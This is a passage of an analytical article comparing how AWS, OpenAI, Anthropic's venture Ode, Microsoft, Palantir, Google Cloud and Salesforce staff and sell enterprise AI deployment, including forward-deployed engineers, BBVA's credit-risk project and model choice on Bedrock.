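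That article also describes a project at BBVA, the bank that tested AWS Context. BBVA's staff had spent months on an application for analysing credit risk when an OpenAI engineer proposed a new design, in which one group of agents checked the work of the others. Accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. AWS also credits AWS Context with a large gain in accuracy on credit-risk questions at BBVA. Either these are two similar systems or both vendors helped with the same one, in which case each may be taking credit for some of the other's work. BBVA is also a founding partner of the Deployment Company, so it isn't a neutral source.

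**Anthropic** shares ownership of its venture, Ode, with investment firms. Ode bought the start-up Fractional AI for its first engineers, and the three lead partners each committed about $300 million, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The original plan was to serve companies such as community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems, which lack the staff to build and run AI systems themselves. Willing (2026), in *Forget the Model Wars. Vendors Are Now Competing on Enterprise AI Deployment*, quotes Anthropic's promise to support them "over the long term". The hypothetical insurer, with two engineers to spare, might prefer long-term support to AWS's promise to leave.

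**Microsoft** emphasizes knowledge of the customer's industry more, which is probably the weakest part of AWS's hiring. At the London Stock Exchange Group, an early customer, Microsoft's engineers worked with frontline staff on tools that answer finance professionals' complex questions. ITPro's *Forward deployed engineers are big tech’s latest gambit to drive AI adoption* reports that Microsoft claimed "meaningful impact" there. TBR expects Microsoft to use such projects partly to develop products, with customers supplying the data to train small models for their industries.

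**Palantir** still differs from the other companies in that its engineers combine ready-made and custom software modules until each customer has something close to its own platform. This takes a lot of people. Until 2016, Palantir had more FDEs than ordinary software engineers, according to Orosz's *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (2025). TBR doesn't expect the big cloud companies to copy this approach, because they want solutions they can sell repeatedly.

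**Google Cloud and Salesforce** are closer to AWS's plan, using some engineers of their own and partners for scale. Salesforce presents its FDEs as adding to its existing consultants and support plans. But every large vendor now uses partners to some extent. OpenAI, for example, has trained FDEs within IBM's consulting business (Greiner, 2026, *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services*). So AWS's rivals have the same problem with quality.

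AWS's clearest advantage over the two AI laboratories is the choice of models. Its customers can run models from either Anthropic or OpenAI on Bedrock, so a pod has less reason to insist on one of them, whereas an OpenAI engineer is unlikely to recommend Claude. If a better model comes out, the insurer can test it and switch without changing cloud provider, but it has less freedom to choose the cloud when it works with AWS.

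The companies don't always compete. AWS told Quartz that it expects to work alongside FDEs from OpenAI and Anthropic. For example, at an insurer, an Ode engineer could work out how Claude should assess a claim while an AWS pod connects Claude to the insurer's systems. The insurer would need to decide in the contract which team to call if the agent pays the wrong person.

AWS also advertises its use of delivery agents more heavily than its rivals do. Most descriptions of the other units focus on the agents they build for customers. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's engineers probably use their own companies' coding agents, and Caylent already used Claude Code for Smarsh, so working with agents is unlikely to set AWS apart for long. The 45-day pod is more distinctive, at least compared with OpenAI's projects of months or years, but it leaves the customer's staff the least time to learn.
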